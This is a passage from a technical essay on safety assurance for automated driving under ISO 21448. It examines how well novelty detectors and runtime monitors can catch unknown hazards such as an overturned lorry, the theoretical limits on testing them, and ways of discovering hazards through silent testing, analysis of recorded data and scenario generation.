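On familiar data, the safety cage rejects almost no pixels. On KITTI-360, two of the networks meet the requirement and the third narrowly fails. On the American images, each network has to reject more than 99 per cent of the pixels to meet it. Even the best network could keep half of them only if the permitted risk rose to about 29 per cent. A car cannot continue driving when it has rejected nearly everything in view, so the safety cage would in effect stop it permanently on those roads.

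Stricter thresholds did not always help either. For PSPNet, they increased the risk on several of the datasets because the system discarded correct pixels faster than incorrect ones.

These results are partly a best case, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds separately on every image, which they acknowledge a moving vehicle could not do. But the results may also overstate the risk, because part of the measured risk reflects differences in labelling and equipment. A2D2 uses more detailed classes than Cityscapes, and some BDD100K cameras point in a different direction.

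The risk that remains after rejection is related to m, the miss rate in the formula, but is not the same quantity. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels and gets 200 wrong, and the detector rejects 100 pixels, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate among the accepted pixels falls from 20 per cent to 13 per cent, which satisfies a 15 per cent limit. But the detector missed 120 of the 200 errors, a miss rate of 60 per cent. An assessor who saw only the lower risk figure could easily overestimate the detector. The rejected pixels relate to a, since rejecting correct labels can lead to needless braking.

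The study does not measure λ or r. Henriksson and colleagues stress that rejecting a prediction does not remove the risk, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution. The errors in the study also come from ordinary street scenes, so any estimate of m from them applies to unknown hazardous events only if the detector performs about as well on those events.

The approach still has strengths as evidence. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they catch incorrect predictions, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Henriksson and colleagues' risk measure counts incorrect predictions. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, adds that the curve of risk against coverage lets safety engineers set requirements for a network in terms they already use. They can choose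 a maximum risk, read off the threshold that achieves it and see how many predictions the monitor will reject.

More recent work has moved towards evaluating the monitor and the system together. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a perception component and its monitor as a pair and penalises the pair whenever the component makes an error that the monitor misses. A good monitor, by the paper's standard, makes the system safer without making it less available. The experiment assumes that a separate monitor detects when the vehicle leaves its ODD, so it tests the harder task of finding errors inside the ODD.

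*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further by measuring how often a vehicle completes its mission when faults are introduced into its planning software. Without a monitor, the success rate was 0.44. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission left the rate at 0.44, despite triggering about 30 fallbacks on average. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command raised it to 0.73 with about 5 fallbacks.

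The better monitor therefore cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 0.56 to 0.27. That figure includes missed faults, failed responses and any failures the monitor itself caused, so it corresponds to the whole formula, not just to m. But the faults were in planning, and a mission could fail simply because the vehicle reached a checkpoint late. The result supports the idea that runtime monitoring can prevent failures, but it does not show how well a novelty detector would do against unknown hazards.

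Developers may also find the formula difficult to apply to their own vehicles because, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint and give no quantified confidence in the probability of failure. They also usually cannot account for how often conditions such as rain or darkness occur. A detector that misses 5 per cent of hazardous events by day and 60 per cent at night has an overall miss rate of 16 per cent if a fifth of those events happen at night, and 38 per cent if three-fifths do.

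## The view that detector tests measure only anticipated novelty

The miss rate largely determines how much an alarm can reduce the danger, so anyone who cites a detector as evidence about Area 3 has to explain where the miss rate came from. Critics of such evidence argue that no test can supply it. To measure a miss rate, engineers have to choose inputs that should raise an alarm, and they can only choose inputs they have thought of. The measured rate therefore applies only to known unknowns, the kinds of novelty that developers anticipated well enough to put into a test set, whereas Area 3 consists of scenarios they did not anticipate.

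Suppose the developers of the motorway car test its detector on 1,000 pictures of deer, cardboard boxes and lost tyres, and it misses 50. They have measured a miss rate of 5 per cent for those three kinds of object. The test set contains no overturned lorries because nobody thought of them, and if somebody had, the scenario would already be known and therefore outside Area 3.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers who had examples of the threats a network will face would normally train the network on them. A monitor is meant to handle the remaining threats, of which the developers have no examples.

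### How far the real miss rate can be from the measured one

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let P be the distribution of the novel inputs in the test and Q the distribution of the unknown hazardous inputs on the road. Once engineers have fixed the threshold, there is a set A of inputs for which the detector stays silent. The measured miss rate is P(A), the probability that an input from P falls in A, and the real one is Q(A). The gap between them satisfies

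|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the largest value of |Q(B) − P(B)| over all sets B of inputs. The inequality holds because A is one of those sets. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Since every miss rate lies between 0 and 1 anyway, a bound of 1 permits any real miss rate at all.

The definition of Area 3 makes the distance 1. Let B be the set of scenarios that the developers have identified. Every scenario in their test belongs to B and no scenario in Area 3 does, so P(B) = 1 and Q(B) = 0.

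Collecting more test images reduces the statistical uncertainty about P(A) but does not change the gap between P(A) and Q(A). With 10,000 independent frames and a measured miss rate of 5 per cent, that uncertainty is only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

This does not imply that the real miss rate is high. Two sets of photographs of the same deer, taken with cameras whose sensor noise differs slightly, could also have a total variation distance close to 1, because a program could tell them apart by the noise. A detector might still give both sets similar scores. If the novelty scores have the same distribution under P and Q, the two miss rates are equal, however different the pictures look. That is a much weaker requirement, and it may well hold for some unknown hazards. But to check it, engineers would need scores for inputs from Q, which they do not have.

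A more realistic assumption is that some unknown hazards resemble the test inputs and others do not. Let w be the fraction of unknown hazards on which the detector has the same miss rate as on the test inputs, and suppose that nothing is known about the rest. If the measured miss rate is 5 per cent, the miss rate across all unknown hazards must lie between 5w per cent, if the detector catches all the rest, and 5w + 100(1 − w) per cent, if it catches none.

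| Share of unknown hazards that resemble the test (w) | Lowest possible miss rate | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 4% | 24% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the earlier fleet example, the vehicle met its acceptance criterion if the detector missed no more than 10 per cent of unknown hazardous events. An assessor who assumes that the detector misses every dissimilar hazard could accept the 5 per cent test result only if w were at least 94.7 per cent, and the test provides no estimate of w.

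### Why no detector catches everything unfamiliar

The choice of test inputs matters because no detector can catch everything that differs from its training data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* for detectors that score one input at a time, even those with perfect knowledge of the distribution of familiar inputs. Their main assumption is that different inputs can share a score. Under these conditions, there are always other distributions on which the detector does no better than random guessing. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, it misses 95 per cent of the inputs from those distributions.

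The proof rearranges the inputs without changing their scores. In Zhang and colleagues' example, familiar inputs are points on a plane, scattered around the origin in a symmetric bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. The detector scores each point by its probability density, which depends only on its distance from the origin. Reflecting every point in the upper left and lower right quarters across the horizontal axis puts all the points in the other two quarters, so the distribution changes. But each point stays the same distance from the origin, so the scores are distributed exactly as before, and no threshold can separate the new cloud from the old.

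The theorem also applies to detectors that average over several frames. Such a detector computes one score from a whole clip, for example ten frames, so the same proof holds with the clip as the input.

The theorem is less damaging to detectors than it may sound, because every point in the rearranged cloud could also have come from the original one, and only the proportions are new. A picture of an overturned lorry is probably different, in that the training distribution would almost never produce it. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the familiar and novel distributions have no inputs in common, a detector with an exact model of the familiar distribution can separate them perfectly. If they overlap, every detector makes some errors. For example, in thick enough fog, a camera may record the same grey picture whether or not there is a lorry ahead.

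Real detectors do not know the familiar distribution exactly, and a tiny error can make them fail. In one well-known failure, some generative models trained to estimate the probability of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, assign higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error and show how small the error can be. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones that should have probability zero. A model that wrongly moves 1 per cent of the total probability to the novel images gives each one a probability of 0.000001, and each familiar image slightly less, 0.00000099. A detector based on these probabilities ranks every novel image as more familiar than every familiar one. Yet the model's average log-probability on familiar data, the usual measure of its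 quality, drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

This kind of error is easiest to make when the novel images form a small set compared with the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that smooth images may form such a set, since far more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a plain surface. A detector might therefore make the same error on the white roof of a lorry, which is a plain surface.

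### When a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Separate theoretical work concerns whether a detector could perform well with enough training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest error that any available classifier could achieve. It must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

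If every pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the available classifiers cannot make a real choice between familiar and novel. The obstacle is overlap, as in the fog example. Fang and colleagues then exclude overlap and consider only pairs that never produce the same input. They find that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

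- For every input, at least one of the available classifiers would flag it.
- The family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed design.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar.

Because the set of training pictures is finite, a new picture can fall between two of them. It might show an ordinary lorry that the developers happened not to photograph, or it might show the first example of something new. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

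Fang and colleagues also prove that, for common network-based detectors, including those that use softmax and energy scores, detection without overlap becomes learnable for a large enough network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a one-megapixel greyscale image can take about 10^2,408,240 different values. The guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited data, so it is of little use to a developer with a few million images.

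A more useful result is that detection is learnable with suitable classifiers for "far" novelty, where at least some fixed distance separates every novel input from every familiar one. Detection may not be learnable for "near" novelty, which resembles the familiar data in content or style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to common evaluation metrics and again proved that detection is not learnable in some scenarios.

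These theorems concern guarantees across whole classes of distributions, so a particular detector may still do well on the unknown hazards of a particular road network. But developers cannot infer from the training data that it will without making some assumption about Q.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues studied what developers lose in practice when they do not know which threat they will face. They compared four ways of assembling the data that developers use to choose a threshold.

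| Data for choosing the threshold | What the developers are assumed to have |
|---|---|
| Familiar images only | No examples of any threat |
| Familiar images and the target threat | Examples of the threat that the monitor will face |
| Familiar images and other threats | Examples of eight threats, but not the one that the monitor will face |
| Familiar images, the target threat and other threats | Examples of all nine threats |

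They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two network designs and four scores. The scores were softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which checks whether an image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three kinds of image degradation (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image deliberately to make the network fail. Each monitor had to reject the network's incorrect predictions, whether or not the image was novel.

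The researchers used each threat in turn as the target, which gave 216 combinations of monitor and threat. They split the target images in half so that no image was used both to set a threshold and to evaluate it.

They also needed a measure for choosing the threshold. They first tried F1, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 runs, it led to a threshold that rejected every image. This can happen when most predictions are wrong. If 90 per cent are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.95. The researchers therefore also tried F1 with the data rebalanced, and the g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts, so it is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

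Tuning on familiar images and the target threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse. With those eight included, leaving out the target threat made no difference, because its examples were too small a share of the mixture to influence the threshold.

Developers who do not know the target can use either familiar images alone or familiar images with other threats. Which approach did better depended on the measure used for tuning, so Dang and colleagues compared each at its best. Familiar images alone did better by g-mean, and the two approaches did not differ significantly by F1. Collecting a broad range of generic threats therefore did not substitute for knowing the target threat.

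They illustrate why with a Mahalanobis monitor under adversarial attack. Some generic threats changed the images greatly without causing errors, while others caused errors through changes too small to see. The scores of correct and incorrect predictions therefore spread out and overlapped, and the threshold was too low or too high, depending on the measure.

The experiment varied only the threshold and used small images and classification tasks, not road scenes. Its statistical tests compare rankings, so they show which approach usually performs better but not by how many percentage points. Still, the result casts doubt on many published figures. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold, and Dang and colleagues note that several studies tune other settings on part of the same data they use for evaluation, which in effect assumes that the developers know the threat in advance.

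### How benchmarks choose their novelty

A 2026 driving benchmark tested nine detectors on anticipated novelty. The researchers used simulated and real driving images, and generated the unfamiliar inputs automatically with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks. Detectors based on distance did best overall, followed closely by those based on probability density, while reconstruction methods were less reliable. These results can help an engineer choose a detector for bad weather. But the researchers had chosen all seven changes before the test began, and none of them puts an unexpected object on the road.

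*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a separate confidence threshold for an object detector in each type of weather, with a statistical bound on the expected share of missed objects. It covers fog, rain, snow and sand, the four subsets of the existing DAWN dataset. These bounds are valuable for known scenarios, but they do not extend to conditions outside these four, such as ash from a wildfire.

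Other benchmarks do contain unexpected objects. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) describes one set made by pasting objects into Cityscapes street scenes and another based on a dataset of road hazards. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and Uhlemeyer, 2021) offers one task for objects of previously unseen categories and another for any obstacle on the road, known or unknown. The table below gives the sizes and sources that *SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists for these and other public datasets.

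| Dataset | Source of the novel objects | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects from a general image collection or the internet, pasted into street scenes | 1,030 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | An existing dataset of road hazards | 375 |
| StreetHazards | Models from an external library, inserted into simulated scenes | 1,500 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Motorcycles, trains and bicycles from an ordinary driving dataset | 810 |
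| RoadAnomaly21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Pictures from the web | 100 |
| RoadObstacle21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Real obstacles on roads | 327 |
| CODA | Unusual objects selected from three driving datasets | 1,500 |

In every case, somebody decided what would count as unusual. The website of a related benchmark, *Anomaly Instance Segmentation*, gives a deer or a cardboard box in the middle of the road as a typical anomaly. Both are sensible things to test, but researchers have already anticipated any anomaly they regard as typical.

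Detectors now do very well on some of these tests. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page, which collects published results, lists best scores of 96.3 per cent on the anomaly task and 94.2 per cent on the obstacle task, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. Critics can accept these results in full and still object to applying the scores to a different population of objects. The anomaly task's 100 images come from the web, and the pictures that people post there are presumably not a random sample of what causes crashes.

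Even the label "novel" can be wrong. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) reports flaws in widely used benchmarks that affect up to 13 per cent of the objects in the out-of-distribution test sets. If 13 per cent of the objects in a test set were familiar, a perfect detector would appear to miss them.

### Testing on novelty the developers did not choose

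Defenders of detector tests reply that developers can simulate ignorance by removing a whole category from the training data and then testing the detector on it. Gong and colleagues argue that developers cannot realistically assume which anomaly a vehicle will meet, so they should build detectors from normal conditions only. The normal scenes in their simulated dataset contain cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles, while trucks and buses appear only in the test scenes. In one example, similar to the overturned lorry, a segmentation network trained without the bus class labelled an overturned white bus on the road ahead as part of the buildings in the background.

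Holding out categories improves on tuning and testing on the same threat, because the detector can't learn the test categories during tuning. But the result applies to Area 3 only if the held-out categories resemble a random sample of the unknown ones, and researchers chose them from a list of categories that already had names.

These tests also usually include too few categories. Thousands of pictures of trucks and buses cover only two. Even if the categories were a random sample and the detector caught every one, results from two categories would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detector that misses up to 78 per cent of all categories. With ten categories the limit is 26 per cent, and it takes 59 to bring it down to 5 per cent.

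A stronger reply is that people other than the developers can write the tests. Hodge and colleagues state that independent testers must verify a model before deployment, using data that the developers did not have during training. An outside team might include overturned lorries, which the developers never considered. That scenario is unknown to the developers when the test is run, so the test covers more than they anticipated.

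The outside team's test inputs still come from its own distribution, not Q. Its members have probably read the same crash reports and used the same public datasets as the developers, so both teams may overlook the same things. But comparing the teams' results is informative. If the detector misses 5 per cent of the developers' inputs and 30 per cent of the outsiders', the developers' figure was too optimistic. If five separate teams all find a miss rate of about 5 per cent, it becomes more plausible that the rate does not depend much on who chooses the inputs. Each test can be used this way only once, because the developers learn from the results.

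Developers can avoid choosing the inputs, which the critics assume somebody must do, by recording ordinary driving and waiting for unknown hazards to occur. The test inputs are then sampled from the road, so P equals Q. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but it is slow. At one event per million kilometres, collecting 59 events takes about 59 million kilometres of driving, and somebody has to recognise each event in the recordings.

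Searching for misses is faster. *OpenAD* (2025) uses a language model that processes images and text to help find and label unusual objects in 2,000 scenarios from five driving datasets, without anyone having to list all the categories beforehand. A tester can also start from the detector and look for inputs that it accepts but should not, much as Zhang and colleagues constructed distributions that their example detector could not recognise.

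Unlike an ordinary test, a search does not require testers to know how often each hazard occurs. Suppose they render 500 vehicle models in every orientation and find no combination for which the detector misses more than 5 per cent of frames. Its miss rate is then at most 5 per cent for any mixture of those combinations, however often lorries overturn, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The result still depends on how realistic the renderings are, and it covers only those 500 models. It would not cover a boat on the road or a lorry covered by its own spilled load.

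### Stating assumptions about the unknown

The remaining reply is that a test does need an assumption about Q, and that we should write it down. Engineers routinely rely on such assumptions when they test brakes on a limited number of roads and expect them to work on others. If the total variation bound were enough to discredit a detector test, it would discredit the brake test as well. The difference is that brake engineers understand how friction depends on the surface, so they have a theory that connects the tested roads to the untested ones.

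Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify assumptions that could play a similar role for detectors. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that detection is not always learnable, even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap and no limit is fixed in advance on the number of examples the algorithm may use. But detection becomes learnable if a gap larger than some distance τ separates the novel inputs from the familiar ones, or if the two never overlap and either kind has a sufficiently smooth probability density.

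Suppose every novel input lies more than τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and raises an alarm otherwise, so its miss rate on such novelty is zero. It raises many false alarms early on, but these become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Developers may be unable to say in advance how many examples that takes, unless they can also assume a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread.

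Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have favourable properties of this kind. That would explain why detectors can score above 90 per cent on road obstacles even though the theorems rule out any general guarantee. It would also mean that a high score depends partly on the benchmark.

Choosing a detector often involves a hidden assumption too. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives the features a detector should use from assumptions about the novel distribution, and shows that different assumptions lead to different ways of shaping those features. A developer who picks one of these methods has therefore assumed something about what the unknown looks like, perhaps without noticing.

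Stating an assumption gives an assessor something specific to examine. The developers of the motorway car might claim that their detector catches everything further than τ from the training images in the network's feature space. An assessor can check that claim, but the developers would also have to argue that unknown hazards lie that far away, and they cannot show this by testing deer and boxes. The network might place a white roof close to its training images of bright sky, and the detector would then accept the frame and the car would keep going. But the assumption can at least be refuted, since a single recorded hazard within τ of the training data would prove it wrong.

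## The view that unknown scenarios shrink through discovery, not alarms

A single recorded hazard can refute an assumption about a detector, and it also lets engineers find out why the car kept going, change the design and test the change. Some engineers think this is the only way to shrink the unknown areas. An alarm may stop the car in front of the overturned lorry, which puts the scenario in Area 4. But the developers still don't know that their object detector misses overturned lorries, and it will miss the next one too.

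This view fits the standard's vocabulary, in which a car braking safely does not by itself make a scenario known. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how engineers expand their catalogue of scenarios by repeatedly finding and addressing triggering conditions, and how they keep monitoring the vehicles after release. The paper says both activities are essential, but that finding enough hazards may be unaffordable if a great many rare ones exist.

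### From first sighting to release

Suppose a human is driving a test car along a motorway some months before release, while the automated driving software runs without control of the brakes. The driver sees an overturned lorry and stops, but the software outputs nothing where the lorry is. When an engineer replays the recording and sees what happened, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Clause 11 covers this kind of exploration, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists real-world scenario exploration and long-term fleet testing among the methods the standard recommends for it.

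The engineers then check the hazard analysis under Clause 6. It probably already lists "fails to brake for a stationary obstacle", because this clause covers hazards regardless of their cause. A hazardous behaviour needs no further SOTIF analysis if every hazard it can create is either generally controllable or harmless, but a collision at 110 km/h is neither. So the developers probably knew about the hazard but didn't know that a lorry's roof could cause it.

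Under Clause 7, they look for the cause and find that the object detector cannot recognise a lorry from its roof and that the radar software discards echoes from stationary objects. They also have to decide how broadly to describe the triggering condition. If they write "white lorry roof", they will fix one scenario, but the same work may also cover a boat that has fallen off its trailer if they write "large obstacle that the camera cannot classify". They conclude that the car's response is unacceptable.

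Clause 8 gives the developers several ways to reduce the risk, including restricting the function. If the detector first registers the lorry at 40 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in time from about 79 km/h, ignoring any delay, so a lower speed limit would help. These developers prefer to modify the system, so they retrain the detector on pictures of vehicles lying on their sides and change the radar software to keep a stationary echo in the car's lane unless the map shows a bridge or sign there. They then update the specification, which takes them back to Clause 5.

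Under Clause 9, the engineers decide how to test the change and what result would be good enough. Under Clause 10, they test the sensing software on images of vehicles in many orientations, then the planning and braking, and finally the whole car, perhaps with a foam lorry on a test track. If the car stops reliably, the tested variants belong to Area 1.

The engineers still have to return to Clause 11, because the new radar software could make the car brake for a bridge that is missing from the map. Needless braking is also hazardous, and Betschinske and colleagues use it as their main example because it can cause a rear-end collision or make passengers fall. Reichenbächer and colleagues add that the standard requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, so finding and fixing the lorry problem is not enough to satisfy the clause.

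Discovering a hazard late can be expensive. Betschinske and colleagues describe a road test that a car passes only if it completes a set distance without any hazardous behaviour. If a hazardous event occurs, the developers may not simply extend the test to make up for it, and if they modify the car, they have to begin a new test. A developer near the end of a long test therefore has a financial reason not to look too hard for new hazards.

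The car then goes to the release review under Clause 12.

### Field monitoring under Clause 13

The 2019 document had a section on field monitoring, but the 2022 edition gave the operation phase its own clause, Clause 13. According to ISO's table of contents, this clause covers the topics developers should observe and the process for evaluating and resolving issues.

Suppose a customer's car later brakes late for a lorry lying on its other side, with its underside facing the traffic. The developers have to decide whether cars already on the road need an immediate restriction, such as a lower maximum speed. They also add the new view to their analysis, modify the system and test it again. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe this loop of feeding issues from operation back into the SOTIF process.

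Field monitoring also lets developers check their release estimate of residual risk, as Betschinske and colleagues point out. If they estimated 0.1 hazardous events per million kilometres, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres should have about ten. If it has 25, the estimate was almost certainly too low, because the probability of 25 or more events would be less than one in ten thousand if it were correct. The developers would then know that they had missed something, even if they hadn't yet identified it.

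This check works only if the monitoring records the events. If the car fails to recognise a lorry lying on the verge but drives past it safely, the failure may go unnoticed.

### What an alarm changes and what discovery changes

The table compares the two approaches for the overturned lorry.

| | Runtime alarm | Development-time discovery |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | During the encounter | Before release, or before a later encounter |
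| What it changes | How the car responds this time | The specification, software or permitted conditions for every car |
| Who must respond | The fallback controller or the driver, within seconds | Engineers, over weeks or months |
| What record it leaves | A log of the score and sensor data, if the developers save one | A described triggering condition, a design change and a repeatable test |
| Where the scenario ends up | Area 4 if the car stops safely, Area 3 if the detector misses the lorry | Area 2 once engineers identify it, Area 1 once they have fixed and tested it |

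The record matters most to people who favour discovery. A future version of the software may lose the ability to recognise lorry roofs, and a repeatable test will reveal this loss, which nobody would otherwise know to look for. A competitor or an assessor can also run the test.

The two approaches overlap when the car saves its data after an alarm and an engineer examines it. The alarm may then both protect the car and lead to a discovery, but the scenario becomes known only once the engineer has examined the data.

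### Silent testing

The test drive in the lorry example is a form of silent testing, in which a driving function runs in the background without affecting the car. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, developed a version for whole vehicles. A human or another automated system drives the real car, while a virtual automated vehicle receives the same sensor data and makes its own decisions but has no connection to the real actuators. If the human brakes for the lorry and the virtual car does not, the developers find the hazard without a collision.

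The method becomes harder once the two cars behave differently. When the real car slows down and the virtual one continues, they are in different places after a second or two, but the sensors still record the view from the real car. Wang therefore converts the positions of detected objects to fit the virtual car's location. The conversion cannot add anything the real sensors did not detect, and the virtual situation becomes less believable as the cars move apart, so the method runs each virtual car for a limited time and regularly starts new ones.

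To avoid saving everything, Wang derives triggers from an index of how critical the virtual car's situation is. A ring buffer holds recent data and continually overwrites the oldest, so when a trigger fires, the system can keep the data from the seconds before the event.

Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, extended the method to perception. They gave a lane-marking detector adversarial images and found that their metrics picked out its corner cases. In field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road, they ran several virtual cars from different starting states to cover more situations in each drive. They discovered unknown unsafe scenarios, especially ones in which the software tended to detect objects that were not there.

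These experiments show that silent testing can reveal hazards that the developers did not design into the test. But the researchers arranged the pedestrian crossings, so the results do not indicate how many hazards the method would find per million kilometres of ordinary driving. The method also depends on either the human driver or the virtual car noticing the danger. If both overlook a lost tyre, their decisions agree and the test misses the hazard.

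### Finding triggering conditions in recorded data

Developers can also look for triggering conditions in data they already have. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) did this to learn why a system that detects vehicles with lidar, or laser scanning, missed objects.

The researchers began with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which conditions influence which others, with a probability for each combination. Experts proposed that the system misses objects because of occlusion (something is in the way), truncation (part of the object is out of view) or reflections, which depend on weather, road surface and lighting. They estimated the probabilities from 80 per cent of their data and searched the other 20 per cent for scenes that fit the network poorly.

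For each object in a test scene, they calculated how improbable the outcome was under the diagram and compared that with the values for outcomes in the training data. Missing a car in plain view with no reflections, for example, would count as rare if the diagram gave such a miss a low enough probability. They flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects had outcomes among the rarest 5 per cent.

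This flagged an average of 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for experts to examine individually. In the run that flagged the most scenes for missed objects, the experts saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. They suggested conditions such as dense traffic, the size of the vehicle and cars loaded on a trailer. They also attributed eight cases to errors in the data labels.

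Adee and colleagues then added some of the suggested conditions to the diagram. If a condition helps explain the misses, adding it should leave fewer scenes unexplained.

| Suggested cause of missed objects | Change in number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban setting | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Whether the vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

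Traffic density also reduced the number of scenes with unexplained occlusion by 49.5 per cent. The result for the setting was inconclusive because 199,645 data points came from motorways and only 863 from towns.

The method therefore identified a triggering condition that the experts had left out and rejected another that had seemed plausible. But traffic density is a fairly ordinary condition. Of the suggested conditions, cars on a trailer are perhaps closest to an overturned lorry, but the researchers could not test that one because nobody had labelled it in the data.

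The rule for flagging scenes may also hide isolated hazards. If a scene contains 30 vehicles and the system inexplicably misses only the overturned lorry, the unusual outcomes make up 3.3 per cent of the scene, below the threshold. Adee and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that the diagram may remain incomplete even after many rounds of improvement. For example, traffic density might be a proxy for a third condition that nobody has identified.

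### Searching for and generating scenarios

Recordings contain only scenarios that cars have already encountered. To find others, developers can generate scenarios in simulation and search for those that make the car fail. An optimisation-based search scores each scenario and repeatedly adjusts its details to raise that score. The score might be the product of how dangerous, unexpected and likely the scenario is, so that the search favours hazards that are new and plausible enough to matter.

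This works well for unusual combinations of familiar factors, such as a cyclist who drifts towards the centre of the lane just as a van pulls out. It works less well for the overturned lorry. If developers estimate likelihood from recorded traffic that contains no overturned lorries, both the estimate and the score are zero. Most searches would never generate the scenario at all, because they can only vary the speeds and positions included as parameters.

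Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 papers on scenario generation, all published before 2023, to see whether the methods met the requirements of ISO 21448. The methods used optimisation, reconstructed scenarios from recorded data, combined elements systematically, relied on experts or chose values at random. The reviewers concluded that none of these methods produced scenarios that met the requirements.

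One reason was that none of the automated methods included every element a real ODD would probably need, such as gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings or a broken bulb in a traffic light. Temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites, received the least attention. The reviewers relied on their own expertise to find these gaps, so their examples are not necessarily a complete list of what is missing.

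Finding hazards also conflicted with covering the ODD. Optimisation is good at producing hazardous scenarios, but it can keep returning to one weakness and miss others. Systematic combination explores more widely but doesn't target hazardous scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend using the techniques together and developing a metric for evaluating a set of scenarios regardless of how it was generated. Because no objective line separates known from unknown scenarios, they counted a scenario as known if it came from real observations, an existing database or an expert.

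*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from October 2026, combines exploration with a search for failures. One language model writes layouts for a simulated robot, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. The robot must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The software runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles, the software requests a similar layout. Otherwise it requests a layout that differs from the recent ones.

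The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The language models' layouts caused more failed runs and more collisions. Each of their layouts also had a written description, which helped the researchers connect failures to causes. For example, the robot failed in layouts where it had to reverse, and the researchers linked this to its lack of a rear-facing sensor. The need to reverse is the triggering condition and the missing sensor is the functional insufficiency, both of which engineers look for under Clause 7.

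However, the random layouts covered the space better. The language models usually chose the maximum numbers of tiles and obstacles and tended to place obstacles in regular patterns. Revisions also had mixed effects. After one revision meant to clear a path near the robot's starting point, collisions fell from 144 to 89, but runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. The researchers recommend using both kinds of generation and acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage.

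The experiment used a robot in a circular room with stationary obstacles, so it provides little evidence of how many unknown hazards the method would find for a car. Developers may well get the idea of an overturned lorry from a language model, since people have written about such crashes, but they would still need a simulator that can show one realistically to their object detector.

### Using a detector to select data

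People who favour discovery over alarms can still use a novelty detector to choose which recordings engineers examine. Fraunhofer IESE's *Runtime Scenario Identification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that fleets must filter what they record because storage and bandwidth are limited. Its tool uses an autoencoder to group traffic scenarios from development data. A new recording that fits none of the groups goes back to the developers as a possible edge case.

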